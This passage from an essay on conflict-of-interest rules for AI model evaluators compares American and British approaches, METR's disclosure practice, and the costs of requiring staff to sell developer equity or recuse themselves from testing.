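The American rules are the strictest on paper in almost every row of the table, but prosecutors bring few cases under section 208. The threat of prosecution probably affects most officials mainly by making them ask an ethics lawyer before they start work. METR's disclosure rule would be the easiest for Britain to copy. The institute could add a sentence to each published evaluation stating whether anyone who worked on it had a financial interest in the developer. This would need no new law and would not reveal the size of anyone's savings.

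### What strict rules cost

The usual objection to strict rules is that the best researchers will refuse to join. There is good evidence that evaluators struggle to compete with developers on pay. Barnes wrote that METR had to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading companies, and that soaring pay there meant fundraising limited its recruitment. An older advert, *METR is hiring ML Research Engineers and Scientists*, offered pay competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area "excluding equity". On its *Careers* page, METR now promises base salaries competitive with the top AI companies and lists no equity among the benefits. Equity is often the larger part of a developer's offer, so matching the salary may close only part of the gap.

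This shows that low pay hurts recruitment, but not how many more people would refuse if they also had to sell shares they had already earned. No evaluator or government appears to have published how many candidates it lost for that reason. The American centre attracted Christiano and Burns under a criminal conflict-of-interest law, so strict rules do not put off everyone with experience at a developer. But both were taking leadership posts, and an engineer considering a junior job might be less willing to give up a large sum for it.

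The financial loss can be large. Investors valued OpenAI at less than $90 billion throughout 2023, when Barnes sold. By autumn 2026 it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Barnes had promised most of any gain to charity. A recruit who needed the money for a house or a family would find the same decision much harder.

Recusal spares the recruit this loss, but the organisation loses some of her work. If five people in a testing team of 12 own equity in the same developer, only seven can test its models, and those seven may know the least about them. If the organisation also keeps shareholders away from rivals' models, the five have little left to do. A large institute can find them other work, such as research on models with no commercial owner, but a team of 12 probably can't and would do better to help them sell their shares.
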